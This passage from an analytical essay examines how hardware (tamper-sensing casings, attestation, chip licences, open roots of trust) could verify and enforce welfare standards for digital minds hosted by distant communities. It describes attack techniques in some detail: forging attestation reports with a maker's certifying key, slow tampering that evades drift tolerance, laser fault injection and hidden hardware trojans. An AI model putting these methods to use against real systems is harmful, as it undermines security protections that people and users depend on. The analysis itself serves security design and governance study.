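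Cameras can cover some of the time between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers. It considers similar remote inspections for exported AI chips, but only as part of a wider system, because a host might fake a video feed.

A host can tamper with the inspectors' equipment too. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes the rules under New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it with an inspector present. The host also stored it between visits. Confirming that a host has not tampered with such equipment remains an open problem. A keeper who leaves sensors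 in a community's data centre for decades would have the same problem, with far more time for tampering.

### A sealed case for every AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes bringing tamper response to the fast chips that run AI. Each chip and all its memory would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which could enforce rules on what the chip does. Any attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secrets on both the AI chip and the guarantee processor, including the key that signs statements about the chip's work. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses.

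The proposal is about governing AI development, but it would also suit enforcing a welfare floor. The guarantee processor could run the welfare check, and keeping all the memory inside the enclosure would leave a host no exposed slot for an interposer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a companion report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, covers both new chip designs and retrofits for existing hardware.

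The design these reports describe is not yet a finished product. O'Gara and colleagues still listed robust protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge. Engineers have built and tested many of the parts, but none of the prototypes described above enclosed a modern AI chip running at full power. They protected a circuit board, an old server, a desktop computer and a container of steel drums.

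### Heat, repairs and spare units

An Nvidia H100 running at full power can give off up to 700 watts of heat. A resin-filled envelope would trap this heat, so the enclosure would need a large heat sink or cooling pipes through its wall. A host would look for weaknesses wherever these passed through.

Tamper detection also complicates repairs. Immler and colleagues designed their device so that not even its owner could service it, because removing the cover breaks the wires. A community would have to replace the whole unit whenever a part failed. If 5% of 10,000 units failed each year, the community would need 500 replacements from a factory the keeper trusted. A technician can open a radio-monitored case, fix it and record a new reference signal. But a host who did this unsupervised could fit an interposer before recording the signal, and the new reference would then include it.

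The evidence on ageing is better for meshes than for radio. Immler and colleagues repeatedly heated their covers to 110 °C and exposed them to damp air at 90 °C, and most readings returned almost exactly to their old values. They did not test the measuring circuit in the same way. Radio signals may drift over the years. Staat and colleagues suggest gradually updating the reference, but warn that this could allow new attacks. If the system accepted small changes as ageing, a host might push a needle in by 0.1 mm a day and reach 40 mm in 400 days without setting off the alarm.

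Spare units probably help a host most, because it can practise on them. Immler and colleagues needed several attempts to carry out some of their attacks, even though they had designed the cover themselves. A host with a warehouse of spares could fail hundreds of times. The key from one PUF casing won't open another, but the host can use the skills it gained on one to attack the next. The keeper could require every unit it supplies, including spares, to report regularly, so that each failed attempt would cause a missing report. This wouldn't stop a host from practising on copies it had built itself.

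### When an alarm could kill the residents

A bank that loses a module full of keys can restore them from a backup, but a resident may be gone for good if its casing erases the only key to its saved states. Overheating from an air conditioning failure could trigger that erasure.

Some modules treat extreme temperatures as an attack. Garb and colleagues cite an HP module that raises a tamper alarm below −20 °C or above 100 °C. A cooling failure might push every casing in a hall past such a limit within the same hour. If the alarms erase what the modules hold, a host who wanted to get rid of its residents, or of the evidence of what it had done to them, could switch off the cooling and call it an accident. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* keeps the alarm circuit separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely, but the host can tamper with the hardware in person.

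Even rare false alarms would add up. If each casing gave one per century on average, a resident would have about a 40% chance of experiencing at least one in 50 years, and might not survive it.

A device could instead report the intrusion and leave everything running. This would make false alarms much less dangerous, but a host who got inside could steal the signing key and sign false reports that all was well. The host could also block the original warning before it left the building.

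| | Device that only reports | Device that erases its keys |
|---|---|---|
| What the keeper sees after a break-in | A warning, unless the host blocks it or forges later reports | No more valid reports |
| What the host can take | Keys and readable minds | Nothing, if erasure is fast enough |
| Result of a false alarm | An unnecessary investigation | Residents paused or lost |
| What a host gains by setting it off | Very little | A way to destroy residents and evidence |

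A better design would probably erase the signing key at every alarm, since residents can survive without it, and would also pause the residents and clear their working memory. It would erase the key to their saved states too, but it would run a resident only if a second copy of that key existed somewhere else. After a false alarm, the residents could restart on another machine, having lost only the time since their last save.

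However, every extra copy of the key gives the host another target. If both copies are in casings in the same hall, the host needs to break into only one, and a single cooling failure can still erase both. The second copy should therefore be kept elsewhere by someone who doesn't answer to the host.

Some residents might not want a second copy, because they would rather be erased than risk being captured by a torturer. A framework could let them choose in advance, as people do with instructions for their medical care. But the keeper would need good evidence that the host had not edited a resident to make that choice, and nobody who had to open the casing could rescue a resident who had chosen erasure.

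## Who holds the keys today, and what could they do with them?

A casing that erases its keys can keep a host out, but a framework keeper can rely on those keys only because someone outside the community certified them. For today's machines, the certifier is Intel, AMD, Nvidia, or a cloud company that designs its own hardware. The keeper, the community and its residents would all have to trust these companies.

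Whoever holds the right keys could have three distinct powers over a community's computers:

| Power | Who has it today | Worst use against a decent community | Worst use on behalf of an abusive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching for machines | Chip makers and some cloud companies | Reporting failures from imaginary machines | Certifying a welfare check that never ran |
| Changing firmware | The same companies | Reading residents' minds through an update | Giving the host a version that forges verdicts |
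| Stopping machines | The host, by cutting the power | Pausing every resident | Letting the machines run after a failed check |

No chip maker has ever dealt with a digital mind, so the last two columns are inferences from how the technology works.

### Where the chain of trust ends

The certificates behind a report lead back to the manufacturer's root key, as Gloria Z notes, and the manufacturer certifies that key itself. A keeper accepts the key because it already trusts Intel or AMD, and no calculation can replace that trust.

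Nvidia plays an especially large part in checking its own GPUs. It certifies each chip's key and publishes the values that genuine firmware should match. It also runs a remote attestation service, through which it confirms the integrity of GPUs in customers' data centres. Control is even more concentrated at Amazon, which designs the hardware for its Nitro Enclaves, owns the buildings and certifies the attestation reports. A customer who uses an enclave to keep data from Amazon must therefore trust that Amazon built it honestly.

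A community that made its own processors would, like Amazon, be certifying its own reports, and a suspicious keeper would have little reason to believe them. To convince the keeper, the community would need to buy its chips from someone the keeper trusted or let outsiders supervise its factory.

O'Gara and colleagues write that the AI chip industry depends on a handful of companies, including Nvidia for design, TSMC for manufacturing and ASML for the machines that make the chips. Most are in countries allied with the United States. O'Gara and colleagues see this concentration as an advantage for governance, because rules for a few companies can cover nearly all powerful AI chips. A community might see it as a danger, since a few governments could put pressure on everyone able to vouch for its machines.

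A company can also withdraw its support for ordinary business reasons. Intel's original attestation service for SGX required a verifier to send each report to Intel, which replied with a signed statement of whether it was genuine. Intel closed that service in April 2025 in favour of a newer system, in which other organisations can store Intel's certificates and check reports themselves. This is better for a distant community because verifiers don't have to contact Intel for every check. But some older processors can't use the new system, so outsiders lost the standard way to verify them. Cloud customers could buy new servers, but a settlement that had left Earth with the old ones would have become unverifiable through no fault of its own.

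### How to certify a machine that does not exist

Someone with access to Intel's certifying key could help an abusive community by forging a report. Like a host with a stolen server key, they could write the false report on an ordinary laptop, but they wouldn't need a key from a real server. They could make a new key, sign the report with it, and use Intel's key to certify that the new key belongs to a genuine Intel chip with the latest firmware.

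The keeper's software verifies two signatures:

Verify(Intel's public key, certificate) = valid

Verify(new public key, report) = valid

Both calculations succeed even though the processor doesn't exist and the welfare check never ran, because neither calculation involves a physical chip. The keeper can defend against a key stolen from one real server by limiting how many residents it will accept from a single processor. That limit doesn't help here, because a laptop can generate keys for 10,000 imaginary processors within seconds.

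The same person could frame a decent community by certifying a processor that doesn't exist as part of its latest shipment, then signing a series of failed verdicts. The community's denial that it ever owned the processor wouldn't clear it, because a guilty community would say the same. It would be even easier to revoke the certificates of the community's real processors. The keeper would then have no report it could accept, even if the residents were perfectly happy.

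A keeper could protect itself by recording each machine's public key on delivery and rejecting all other keys. A forger would then need a real chip's private key. But AMD's signing keys change with each firmware update, so the keeper would have to go back to AMD for new certificates. And if a maker had kept copies of the secrets it built into its chips, it could sign as any of them.

There is no well-known case of a chip maker certifying a false report, and a company caught doing so could lose its confidential computing business. This is some comfort to a bank, but less to residents whose treatment matters to a government, because a government could order a company to cooperate and keep quiet about it.

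Outsiders can't fully check a chip's design, even if the maker vouching for it is honest. Singh and colleagues note that many enclave products are proprietary and closed to varying degrees, which makes it hard to establish how they work or to test their makers' claims. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using enclaves to govern AI. A valid certificate can confirm that Intel made a chip, but not that the chip's design has no backdoor.

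### The update that nobody can refuse

Processors accept new firmware only if the maker has signed it. This stops a host from installing its own version, but it lets the maker install almost anything. A signed update could copy residents' memories to a place the host can read, or record the approved program's measurement while loading a different one.

Security practice makes it hard for a community to refuse an update. A keeper that follows the advice to distrust old firmware will treat any community that doesn't install the latest version within a reasonable time as unverified. The community must accept whatever the maker signs or lose its good standing. Reading the source code before installing would help, provided the maker published it and the community could confirm that the update was built from that code.

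The US government has already tried to use this power. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. With Apple's signature, the phone would have accepted the software whether or not its owner agreed. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone.

An update can also add powers that a chip lacked when the community bought it. O'Gara and colleagues note that some governance mechanisms may not require new hardware, only changes to firmware or drivers that use features chips already have. A community might therefore inspect its processors on arrival and find no way for an outsider to stop them, then install a security update ten years later that adds one.

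### Chips that need a licence

The host of a distant machine controls its network connection and can block a command to switch it off. Offline licensing avoids this problem by making the chip stop unless it receives permission to continue. O'Gara and colleagues describe it as a cryptographic mechanism that lets a chip operate only if it has a licence. They suggest that governments might want it if the risks from AI became serious enough, or for use with less trusted actors.

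A simple licence might look like this:

licence = Sign(licensor's key, chip's number || licence number || allowance)

The chip checks that the signature is valid and that the licence is meant for it and is newer than the last one. It then adds the allowance to an internal counter, which counts down as the chip works. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops. "Offline" means the chip doesn't need a live connection to the licensor, since someone can deliver the licence as a small file.

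The allowance could be a number of operations, which avoids relying on a clock the host might tamper with. A GPU that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 2.6 × 10²¹ in 30 days, so a licence for that number would last a month at full speed or two months at half speed. The counter has to be inside the chip, as in Christiano's design for preventing rewinds.

The keeper could enforce a welfare floor by sending each new licence only after a satisfactory report. This is much less effective over long distances. If a community is ten light-years away, the next licence arrives 20 years after the report is sent, so the machines must already have enough allowance to run for that long. A host that begins abusing its residents just after sending a good report can therefore continue for at least 20 years. A representative of the keeper living nearby could respond faster, but the community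 would then have to trust the representative with the licensing key.

Whoever holds a decryption key outside the community has a similar power. Singh and colleagues explain that remote attestation can give assurance about an enclave before anyone sends it secrets. A community could encrypt its residents' saved states and leave the key with an outside service, which would release it only to an enclave that presented an acceptable attestation report. Without the key, the host could not read the saved states.

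Withholding a key prevents residents from starting, but doesn't stop those already running, because their enclave has the key in memory. A host could avoid the next check by never restarting. To prevent this, the enclave's software could delete the key every month and request it again, which would make the key work much like a licence.

The community could avoid depending on an outsider by using sealing, which ties stored secrets to a particular enclave or device. Nobody elsewhere could then block a restart. But if the device broke, its residents could be lost, which is why a second key outside the building seemed attractive.

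### Tracking chips and stopping them

Legislators have already argued about whether outsiders should be able to stop AI chips from working. In 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who designed several chips, told Reuters about a planned bill against chip smuggling into China. It would have directed regulators to write rules for tracking chips after sale and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up.

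Foster went on to cosponsor the Chip Security Act, which concentrates on tracking. Eight House members introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods that the draft would allow: inspecting facilities, having companies attest to where their chips are, and requiring chips to send location signals.

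A common way to use such signals is to time a chip's signed reply to a message from a server in a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within

300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

This could show that a chip sold to Singapore had not gone to Beijing, but not which building the chip was in or what was running on it. It works only if the signing key is still inside the chip, since someone who had extracted the key could reply from anywhere.

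The draft also tries to separate tracking chips from stopping them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the draft does not require kill switches and would prohibit features that disable a chip without due process. The draft postpones more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. A welfare framework could copy this arrangement by letting the keeper verify machines but requiring a court's decision before anyone stopped them.

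The act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office. By July 2026, its supporters expected to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the measure would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Congress had not yet passed the combined package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

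In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A community negotiating over its own chips would have the same difficulty, because the people who know most about what the hardware can do may have reasons not to say.

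### A backdoor that nobody can disprove

China, as a buyer of chips, has objected to the possibility of such controls. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a system) in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator's concerns included tracking and remote shutdown, which US politicians had recently discussed publicly.

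Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches and backdoors create single points of failure that attackers could also exploit. The main example is the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to decrypt private calls. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

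This is a good argument against adding a switch, but it couldn't settle whether the H20 already had one. A modern GPU contains tens of billions of transistors, so a buyer who inspects one and finds no backdoor can't conclude that there isn't one. The buyer has to rely largely on the word of the company that would have installed it. China didn't need evidence that Nvidia had installed a backdoor to be suspicious. It only had to believe that Washington could force Nvidia to install one. A self-governing community would have the same reason to worry about a framework keeper.

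Nvidia also distinguishes backdoors from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature. It drew on this distinction in December 2025, when it described a new monitoring service for data centres as optional and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

Less than a year later, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that the service, by then called Fleet Intelligence, would no longer be optional for some customers. Companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its GPUs would have to use it to prove where their chips were. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department uses the service's records in audits and that the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive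 was due to face questions from Congress.

Fleet Intelligence is still monitoring software, and the announcement describes no way for Nvidia to turn chips off. But the change shows how quickly a voluntary report can become a condition of doing business. A community that agreed to send the keeper optional welfare reports could reasonably expect them to become compulsory after the first scandal elsewhere.

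The purpose of a control can also change. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip companies might use these mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service, for instance by stopping customers from using cheaper gaming GPUs for large-scale AI training. They also warn that governments could use the mechanisms for surveillance or to suppress legitimate activities, and want rules on who may see and act on the information. A licence meant to prevent torture could similarly be used to collect fees or enforce a trade embargo.

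### Should an owner be able to override a report?

People had much the same quarrel over home computers in the early 2000s. Several large companies were promoting "trusted computing", which would let a PC prove to outsiders what software it was running. Singh and colleagues recall that critics saw it as serving vendors at users' expense, because it could enforce restrictions on copying music and films and tie customers to one company's products.

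Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing" because the machine would follow the instructions of companies instead of its owner. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, warned that it could support remote censorship by letting outsiders order programs to delete files. He also noted that the military defines a trusted component as one that can break your security policy. A community that relied on Intel's hardware to enforce its welfare standards would have to trust Intel in this sense, because Intel could break those protections.

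Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise in 2003 called owner override. The chip would still measure the software and sign reports, but an owner physically at the computer could tell it to sign a report of their choice. Suppose a website accepted only visitors who could prove they were using a particular company's browser. Someone with a rival browser could have the chip report the approved one, and the website couldn't tell the difference.

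Owner override keeps much of the security benefit for the owner. A virus can't press a button on the front of the machine, so an owner who hasn't used the override can still rely on a report to reveal tampering. But outsiders can no longer use the report against the owner's wishes. Schoen considered that an advantage, since those outsiders were mostly companies trying to control their customers.

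In a self-governing community, the override would make the welfare check useless, because the host owns the machines and can trigger the override. The host could load the version of the check that raises no alarm below 90, then use the override to produce a signed report describing the approved version. XCA needed a flaw in AMD's processors to forge such a report, but the override would let the host forge one without a flaw.

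Schoen's proposal works for home computers because the owner is also the person who needs protection. Residents of a server may instead need protection from its owner. Cloud computing has already moved some way toward protecting users from the machine's owner. Singh and colleagues point out that cloud enclaves place controls on the provider's machines, whereas the earlier technology placed them on the user's.

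Giving the override to residents instead would not help much. A contented resident could use it to keep the keeper out of its private affairs, but a host could force an abused resident to use it, or edit the resident until it wanted to. A better compromise might be to let a community refuse to send a report but never falsify one. If the community refused, the keeper would mark its machines as unverified and look for other evidence. Refusing would still have consequences, just as the website would turn away Schoen's visitor for refusing.

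### What should happen after a failed check?

An automatic shutdown is the simplest response to a failed check, but it would often be a terrible one. It would pause everyone on the machine, and could kill them if the machine hasn't saved their states. If it has, they may experience no gap, but they could wake to find that their friends elsewhere had aged 50 years.

False alarms would make automatic shutdowns intolerable. Take the earlier community of a million residents, with a check that wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy minds each day, and suppose that each machine holds 100 residents. The chance that a machine has at least one false alarm on a given day is

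1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

With 10,000 machines, about 950 would stop every day, pausing around 95,000 residents. The check would have correctly identified nine of those residents as suffering, and nearly all the others would have been paused unnecessarily.

A pause after a true alarm may be a mercy because it stops the victim's pain for the moment, but it doesn't rescue the victim, since the host still has the machine. If the host also has a readable copy of the victim, it can continue the abuse on other hardware. It might also warn residents that anyone who complained to the keeper would get the whole machine switched off.

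The threat of a shutdown works best against leaders who care about their residents, but those leaders are the least likely to need threatening. A host that runs minds for forced labour might give in because it would lose money if they stopped, but one that tortures minds for pleasure would lose only its victims, and it could perhaps replace them.

The keeper could begin with responses that put less of the burden on residents:

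- It could repeat the check and let the resident speak privately to someone outside the community.
- It could have the enclave block the host's requests to edit, copy or rewind that resident, using a monitor like the one in *KNOX*.
- It could let the resident move, in encrypted form, to a different host.
- It could restrict the host's trade or refuse to certify new machines, while leaving the old ones running.

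Blocking edits is probably the best automatic response, because a false alarm would do the resident very little harm and the enclave can block them without a message from the keeper. Moving the resident would do more good, but it needs the host's cooperation, since encrypted data still has to travel over the host's network. Pausing the resident would be a last resort, ideally at the resident's request.

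Secure hardware can't make an unwilling host keep its residents running, and enclaves such as TDX were never meant to. A chip can be built to stop working without a licence, but the host can still cut off its electricity. A minimum welfare standard that included a right to go on living would therefore have to rely on something outside the hardware, such as penalties for the host or copies of consenting residents kept in another community.

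Innocent failures also stop the reports, so if a keeper withheld the next licence whenever reports stopped, a two-week power cut could lead to a permanent shutdown.

### A switch over the community's existence

The keeper can argue that residents already live under a switch, which their host controls, and that an outside authority with less interest in exploiting them might use such power more responsibly. Without a switch of its own, the keeper might learn that a community was torturing a million minds and be able to do nothing. Forethought worries that settlements may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case force might not be an option either. A licence could end the abuse without an invasion, and communities that met the floor might hardly notice the renewals.

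The community can reply that a licence leaves the host's switch in place and adds a second one, so the residents keep running only while both stay on. If a keeper has a 0.1% chance each year of wrongly stopping a community, whether through malice, a bug or a lost signing key, the risk is about 10% over 100 years and about 63% over 1,000 years. Long-lived minds would have reason to care about the 1,000-year risk.

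The keeper could also benefit from the switch without using it. It could hint that renewals might be late unless the community changed its marriage laws or voted as the keeper wanted on an unrelated matter. With a million lives at stake, the community would find it hard to refuse, even if it suspected a bluff. Carrying out the threat would also be easier than invading, because the keeper would only have to withhold the renewals.

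Licences also make communities depend on the keeper's survival. If war or political collapse destroyed the keeper, every chip would eventually use up its allowance and stop. Designers could let chips run freely after a long period without messages from the keeper, but a host controls the connection, so it could block those messages and wait. The chips couldn't distinguish this from the keeper's destruction. A very long allowance, perhaps a century, would give a decent community time to find another licensor, but it would also let an abusive community keep running for just as long.

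If 990 of 1,000 communities are decent, a universal switch puts the residents of those 990 at risk to control the other ten. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the abuse is and how reliable the keeper is. A keeper that could both forge reports and withhold licences would be especially dangerous, because it could fabricate evidence for a shutdown and then carry it out.

A narrower licence, covering the host's privileges instead of the residents' lives, might give the keeper much of what it wants. The host would need a current licence to create, copy or edit minds, or to change their surroundings. If the licence ran out, existing residents would keep running and gain control of their surroundings, much as in Christiano's secure homes. A mistake by the keeper would then inconvenience the community's leaders without shutting down any residents. The host could still end residents' lives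 by cutting the power in retaliation, but the keeper would no longer help it do so.

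## Could rival communities share control of the root of trust?

Each brand of chip depends on one company to certify it, so a framework keeper and a community that distrust each other must both trust that company. Rivals would do better with an arrangement in which no single party could forge a verdict or read a resident's mind. Engineers have proposed several such arrangements, and arms-control scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s.

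### Asking three makers the same question

The simplest arrangement is to buy chips from several makers, run the same welfare check on each, and accept a pass only if all the reports agree. Much of its appeal is political. Gloria Z thinks parties to an AI treaty would probably refuse to rely only on manufacturers from one country. Flashbots, a research group that works on Ethereum, points out that an American, a Brazilian and a Chinese person have very different opinions of companies like Intel and Huawei. Because every report must agree, rival communities don't have to settle which makers are trustworthy, as long as each community believes the reports of at least one maker on the list.

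Suppose there are three makers, and that a host has a 10% chance of being able to compromise each one's chips. If those chances are independent, the probability that the host can forge a unanimous pass is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But each chip has to read the residents' data in order to check it, so one weak chip is enough for a leak:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271

With a single maker, both figures would be 0.1. Adding two more makes a forgery 100 times less likely and a leak almost three times more likely, which is a good bargain for the keeper and a bad one for the residents. A unanimous rule also lets anyone who controls one maker's chips spoil a genuine pass. Accepting any two matching reports would make that harder, at the price of easier forgeries:

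| Rule | Chance of a forged pass | Chance of a spoiled pass | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One maker | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All three must agree | 0.001 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| Any two must agree | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.271 |

The assumption of independence is doubtful. TEE.fail and DDRop each worked against both Intel and AMD, whose servers use the same standard memory and encrypt it in similar ways. Chipmakers also share suppliers. Flashbots' *ZTEE* explains that chip designers often license components such as memory controllers from outside firms, and that a handful of companies make most of the industry's design software. A backdoor in one of those products could end up in all three brands.

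Even a small chance of a shared flaw makes a forged unanimous pass much more likely. Suppose each maker still has a 10% chance of being vulnerable, but there is a 2% chance of a single flaw that affects all three. The probability of a forged unanimous pass then rises from 0.001 to about 0.02. The probability of a leak falls slightly, to 0.24, because the failures tend to happen together.

Running a resident on three brands of chip at once might create three minds, with the same risk of extra suffering as re-running a resident for an audit. The keeper can therefore safely repeat only a check that reads a stored state without running it. That state would most naturally come from the enclave where the resident lives. If the host has compromised that enclave, it can give all three checkers the same forged state, in which the resident appears happy, and the probability of a false pass goes back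 up to 0.1.

Multi-party computation can reduce leaks by having several machines jointly calculate a result while each holds only a meaningless fragment of the data. If the data is split among machines from three makers, and the fragments are useless until all three are combined, a host would have to compromise all three makers to read anything. Flashbots roughly estimates that this makes computation 10 to 10,000 times slower. Hardware that could otherwise check a million residents a day would check between 100 and 100,000, so this might suit occasional audits but not constant monitoring.

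### Chips with published designs

Rivals could agree on one design that all of them can read, instead of buying from several secretive makers. Several open-design projects exist, and most focus on the root of trust, the small circuit that stores a device's keys and verifies the first software the device loads.

OpenTitan is the furthest along of the open designs for a root of trust. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) describes it as the first open-source root of trust in silicon, the product of seven years' work. By March 2026, shops were selling Chromebooks with OpenTitan chips made by Nuvoton, and Google expected to deploy OpenTitan in its data centres later that year. Anyone can read the design and, with enough money, have it manufactured.

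OpenTitan also lets a chip's owner approve firmware updates without the manufacturer's signature. This would free a community from having to install whatever the manufacturer signs. But the host owns the community's machines, so it could approve firmware that forges verdicts. Rivals sharing such a chip would want a joint body to own it, at least for approving firmware.

Caliptra, which Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded in 2022, is a block that designers build into a larger processor. According to Bryankel's *Caliptra 2.1* (2025), a post on Microsoft's engineering blog, it contains about 1.64 million logic gates, around 62% of which handle cryptography and keys. Outside firms check the design with mathematical proofs, and the project publishes its test results. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project, lists it as committed for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips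 and for AMD's server products. These commitments are weaker evidence of adoption than chips on sale would be, and Bryankel reports broad adoption without naming a finished product.

Caliptra's developers are also working on a way for parties other than the maker to certify a chip. The August conference programme from CHIPS Alliance (2026) includes a talk by Google and AMD engineers on letting data-centre operators and their tenants install their own certificates. The chip generates a new key pair and uses its existing identity to prove where the keys came from, and the operator or tenant then certifies them. A community, a keeper and a neighbouring community could each certify the same chip this way and trust it only while all three certificates were valid. However, the proof depends on the identity that the maker gave the chip, so if the maker lied about that identity, all three certificates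 would be wrong too.

The best test so far of whether openness helps comes from a much smaller chip. TROPIC01 is a secure element, a chip that stores keys for devices such as cryptocurrency wallets. Its Czech maker, Tropic Square, announced in *TROPIC01 The Future Proof Secure Element Now in Full Production* (2025) that it was shipping in volume. The wallet maker Trezor uses it. Tropic Square then gave samples to the security team of Ledger, which sells competing wallets.

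The audit began in December 2025, and within two months Ledger's team had broken in. According to Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026), the team ground away the back of the chip and fired a laser at it, which made it skip the signature check on new firmware. The team could then run its own code, but one protection built into the circuitry still worked. Tropic Square's engineers looked for a way around that protection and found one. They told Ledger's team only that it existed, and the team then found one of its own.

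This is encouraging for anyone who wants rivals to share a root of trust, since a competitor found a serious flaw and the maker publicly acknowledged it. However, the price of the laser equipment, upwards of €30,000, would deter a burglar but not the leaders of a community. Repaired chips were due in late 2026, but a distant settlement would be left with the old ones. Tropic Square is also withholding the full technical report until spring 2027, so even here the maker and one auditor will know how to break the chip well before most of its users do.

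*Trezor and Tropic Square reveal a vulnerability in the TROPIC01 chip* (The Cryptonomist, 2026) reports that Trezor's customers lost nothing because the flaw affected only one of the wallet's three physical security layers. Matěj Žák, Trezor's chief executive, attributes the design to a policy of not relying on a single source of trust. So combining chips from several vendors already works for a wallet, where the chips only have to guard a tiny secret, but a welfare check also has to open and read what it protects.

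None of these designs could run a digital mind. They would sit inside or beside a fast processor whose design is secret, and could verify the software it loaded but not everything it did afterwards. According to Halfacree's *The COSMIC Project Aims to Deliver a CHERI-Powered Open Source Secure Enclave*, a British project called COSMIC aims to provide an open-source enclave for more capable chips by 2028. Foresight Institute's *Sudo ML* (2026) describes Project Sovereign, which comes closest of all these efforts to what rival communities would need. It is still building its chips, which users could check for backdoors themselves.

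### From the published design to the finished chip

Two rival communities could read every line of OpenTitan's design, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether the chip in front of them follows it.

A chip design begins as code that describes how the chip's outputs depend on its inputs. Software turns the code into a list of logic gates, then into a layered image showing where every wire and transistor goes. The factory prints that image onto silicon. An inspector needs the image to check a finished chip, but designers usually can't publish it because it reveals how the factory's process works, and factories make their customers sign agreements to keep that secret. *Trustless TEE update. August 24*, a progress report on the Flashbots research forum, criticizes many supposedly open projects for releasing only the code, which nobody can compare with the actual chip.

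Some factories allow publication for old processes. The most advanced such process that Flashbots found prints features at 130 nanometres, while the best factories print them at around 2. Making the same chip at 28 nanometres, itself an old process, can change the cost by a factor of 20 and the speed or power use by a factor of five to ten. A community that insisted on complete openness could have a trustworthy chip for storing keys, but its residents would run extremely slowly on such hardware, if they could run on it at all.

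Someone could add a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious circuit, between the design and the finished chip. The factory could do it, and as many as ten other parties may handle the chip during packaging and testing. A typical trojan would leak the signing key when it receives a secret trigger, such as a particular 64-bit number. Flashbots estimates that recognising such a number takes a little over 100 gates. That is about 0.006% of the gates in a block the size of Caliptra.

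Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it, because there are 2⁶⁴ possible triggers and an inspector who tried a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Some trojans don't even add any gates. A factory could make a random-number generator predictable by changing the chemical treatment of a few existing transistors, which would leave the chip's layout exactly as designed.

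Flashbots admits that a hidden trojan is less pressing than an attack over the network or by someone with access to the machine. It still argues for what it calls zero-trust execution environments, fast processors that would stay secure against both their owners and their makers, because not everyone harmed by a backdoor could sue. A bank could, but someone in another country who relied on the chip without signing a contract probably couldn't. A digital resident would be in an even weaker position.

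### Looking inside the silicon

The most reliable way to find a trojan is to shave the chip down one layer at a time and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, which can reveal even chemical changes to single transistors. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can only check a sample.

Sampling works well against a maker that cheats on a large scale. If 100 chips in a shipment of 10,000 contain a trojan and inspectors destroy 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one chip contains a trojan, their chance is 3%. A keeper could limit what one bad chip can hide by accepting reports on at most 100 residents per processor, but 100 hidden victims would still be a serious failure for a minimum standard.

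Other methods leave the chip intact. An X-ray technique called ptychography can map a whole chip in three dimensions, but it needs a machine the size of a building. A much cheaper method, known as IRIS, uses infrared light, which passes through silicon but not metal. A camera pointed at the back of a chip can show roughly how densely the transistors are packed, but not how the wires connect them. IRIS would reveal a large extra circuit but could easily miss a small one. Its supporters want designers to spread important calculations over many gates, so that a trojan would have to be large to interfere with them.

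Infrared inspection also conflicts with the casings that protect a chip from its host. The camera needs a clear view of the chip's back, which rules out most resins and wire meshes. Ledger's team attacked TROPIC01 from the back, so a chip that is easy to inspect may also be easier to break into. Inspectors could check the chip before it is sealed, but whoever applied the seal would then briefly have unsupervised access to it. Similarly, smaller features are harder for an attacker to probe but also harder for an inspector to see.

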